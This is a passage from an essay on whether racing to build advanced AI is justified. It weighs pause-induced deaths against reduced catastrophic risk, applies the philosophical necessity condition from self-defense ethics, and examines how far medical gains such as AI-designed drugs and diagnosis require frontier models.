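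Changing the other assumptions can just as easily help Barnett. If ten years of waiting cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, k would have to be more than 80 to justify the wait. He also thinks too many people would die during a two-year pause that halved the risk, but a k of only about 1.7, which is a fairly weak preference for not causing deaths, would reverse that conclusion.

Barnett's opponent in the debate conceded that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause is bad on utilitarian grounds unless it cuts the risk by around one percentage point a year. This is close to the 0.76 points in the model above. The opponent expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more, so the two disagreed more about whether extra time would make AI safer than about ethics.

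They also discussed what a pause would mean for one person. Barnett pointed out that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45. His opponent, who was in the same age group, used an AI research tool to make a more personal estimate of between 1.5% and 3%. Only about a third of that risk came from chronic illness, where advanced AI would probably help most. The rest came mainly from accidents and other causes such as suicide, where AI's effect was less clear. For young adults, then, s may be well below 1. Most people who die are much older, and for them s depends largely on whether AI can treat ageing.

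### Whether a safer means would do

Even if the benefits of racing pass the threshold, they don't justify racing when a safer method would produce the same benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that people may infringe someone's right for the sake of a greater good only if the good is substantially greater than the harm and the infringement is necessary to achieve that good.

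In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Seth Lazar shows that necessity is a separate condition. A man can save himself and nine others from an attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her, but a shot at her leg might also injure a bystander. If that were the only way to save the ten people, the risk to the bystander might well be justified, but it isn't justified when the man can aim at her arm instead. The people AI endangers are like the bystander, because they have threatened nobody. They can object to an unnecessary risk even if it comes with enormous benefits.

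Joel Joseph and Theron Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, show how demanding this condition is. Suppose you can stop an attacker with a small grenade that will destroy one of his arms or a large one that will destroy both his arms and both his legs. You may use the large grenade if it is the only one you have, but not if the small one would also save you. They argue that a separate benefit to someone else doesn't easily change this. You may not destroy the attacker's other three limbs even if doing so would also save a stranger from losing three of hers. People who have attacked nobody should have at least as much protection as a man who is trying to kill you.

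A company therefore has to justify a dangerous system by what it would achieve beyond a safer one. Suppose a specialised system could find a certain cancer drug as quickly as a general one that might escape control. The company can't count the drug in favour of the general system. The general system's other benefits must be much greater than the extra harm it risks.

Developers can meet the condition without knowing everything. In another of Lazar's examples, a man shoots his attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. Lazar thinks we should judge necessity by the evidence available to the man, and on that evidence he had to shoot. By the same standard, developers don't have to wait for a safe method that nobody has reason to expect. But a company that never looked for a safe method could hardly use the man's excuse, since he couldn't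 have been expected to know about the button.

Lazar also warns against ignoring how likely each method is to work. If disarming an attacker has a 50% chance of success and shooting her has 90%, we shouldn't demand that the defender disarm her just because disarming her is gentler. This helps the case for racing, because specialised AI may be safer but find fewer cures. We then have to ask how many more people general AI would save, and how much sooner.

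In the model, s should therefore include only the deaths that racing would prevent and safer methods would not. If specialised systems and slower development would together prevent half of the deaths that racing would prevent, the limits on delay double.

### How many cures need the most advanced AI

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring and an encouraging example of what existing methods can do. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that on 9 September it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. It calls the trial the first at this stage for a drug from generative AI. Since a drug usually takes years to get that far, the systems that designed this one must be much older than the models companies are now racing to build. A pause in training new models would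 not have to interrupt the trial.

The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Such slow trials don't imply that delaying AI by a year would lead to few additional deaths. If a future drug needs four years of testing, discovering it a year later means that patients get it a year later. Slow trials affect who is harmed by a delay more than how many people are harmed. A drug that nobody has yet discovered is unlikely to save someone with a year to live, however fast AI companies go. A delay would most harm people who will be dying when the drug would otherwise have arrived.

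An AI system that designs drugs would save fewer patients soon if the shortage were of places to test drugs, not of time. Suppose a country can run only 100 large trials a year and already has 300 promising drugs waiting. Designing 1,000 more would save many additional patients soon only if some were better than those already waiting.

Testing may already be falling behind in science more generally. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. If so, more laboratories and larger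 trials might help patients more over the next few years than a more capable model would, without endangering anyone outside those laboratories and trials.

Existing AI could also save lives through better diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October that compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

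Results with simulated patients may not carry over fully to a crowded hospital, and a correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment. Still, a gap this large suggests that hospitals could save many people with existing AI. Those lives can't count in favour of racing to build more powerful models, because a company could stop training such models and still improve its diagnostic system.

Supporters of faster AI can draw a different lesson from the same study. The system's ability to ask sensible questions and interpret the answers probably depends a good deal on progress in general-purpose models. If companies had stopped working on those models five years ago because specialised medical software seemed sufficient, patients might never have had this help. Anyone who says present systems are good enough for medicine could likewise be underestimating what further progress would bring.

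The larger argument for general systems is that they could speed up every stage of research, whereas a specialised tool speeds up only one. With a program that designs molecules, people still have to find the right biological target, plan the trial, recruit patients and manufacture the drug. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers could work on all of these at once. They might also invent better ways to predict which drugs will fail, so fewer trials would be wasted. Bostrom imagines superintelligence regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and restoring old people to youthful health, which no drug like rentosertib would do.

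The survey is weak evidence against this possibility because it reflects scientists' experience with tools that save them several hours a week, not with systems that could do their jobs. AI that only proposes hypotheses will lengthen the queue for testing, but AI that could also run laboratories might shorten it. Even then, researchers would need time to see what a treatment does inside the human body. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later, they would have to wait ten years unless an earlier measurement could show it.

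General AI may well be necessary for the largest medical gains, such as a treatment for ageing itself. But the alternative to racing to build it is usually to develop the same kind of system more slowly, so racing only brings those gains sooner. If careful development would take three years longer, racing would save only the people who would die because of the delay, excluding those whom existing drugs, specialised AI and better hospitals could save in the meantime.

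That could still be tens of millions of people, so premise 4 is not obviously true. Their lives could outweigh the danger if k is 1 and the cut in risk is small, but would not if k is 10 or more and the cut is even one percentage point. A developer that appeals to these patients should therefore be able to say which diseases it expects its next model to help cure, why its present models can't do the work, and how much finishing three years sooner would increase the danger.
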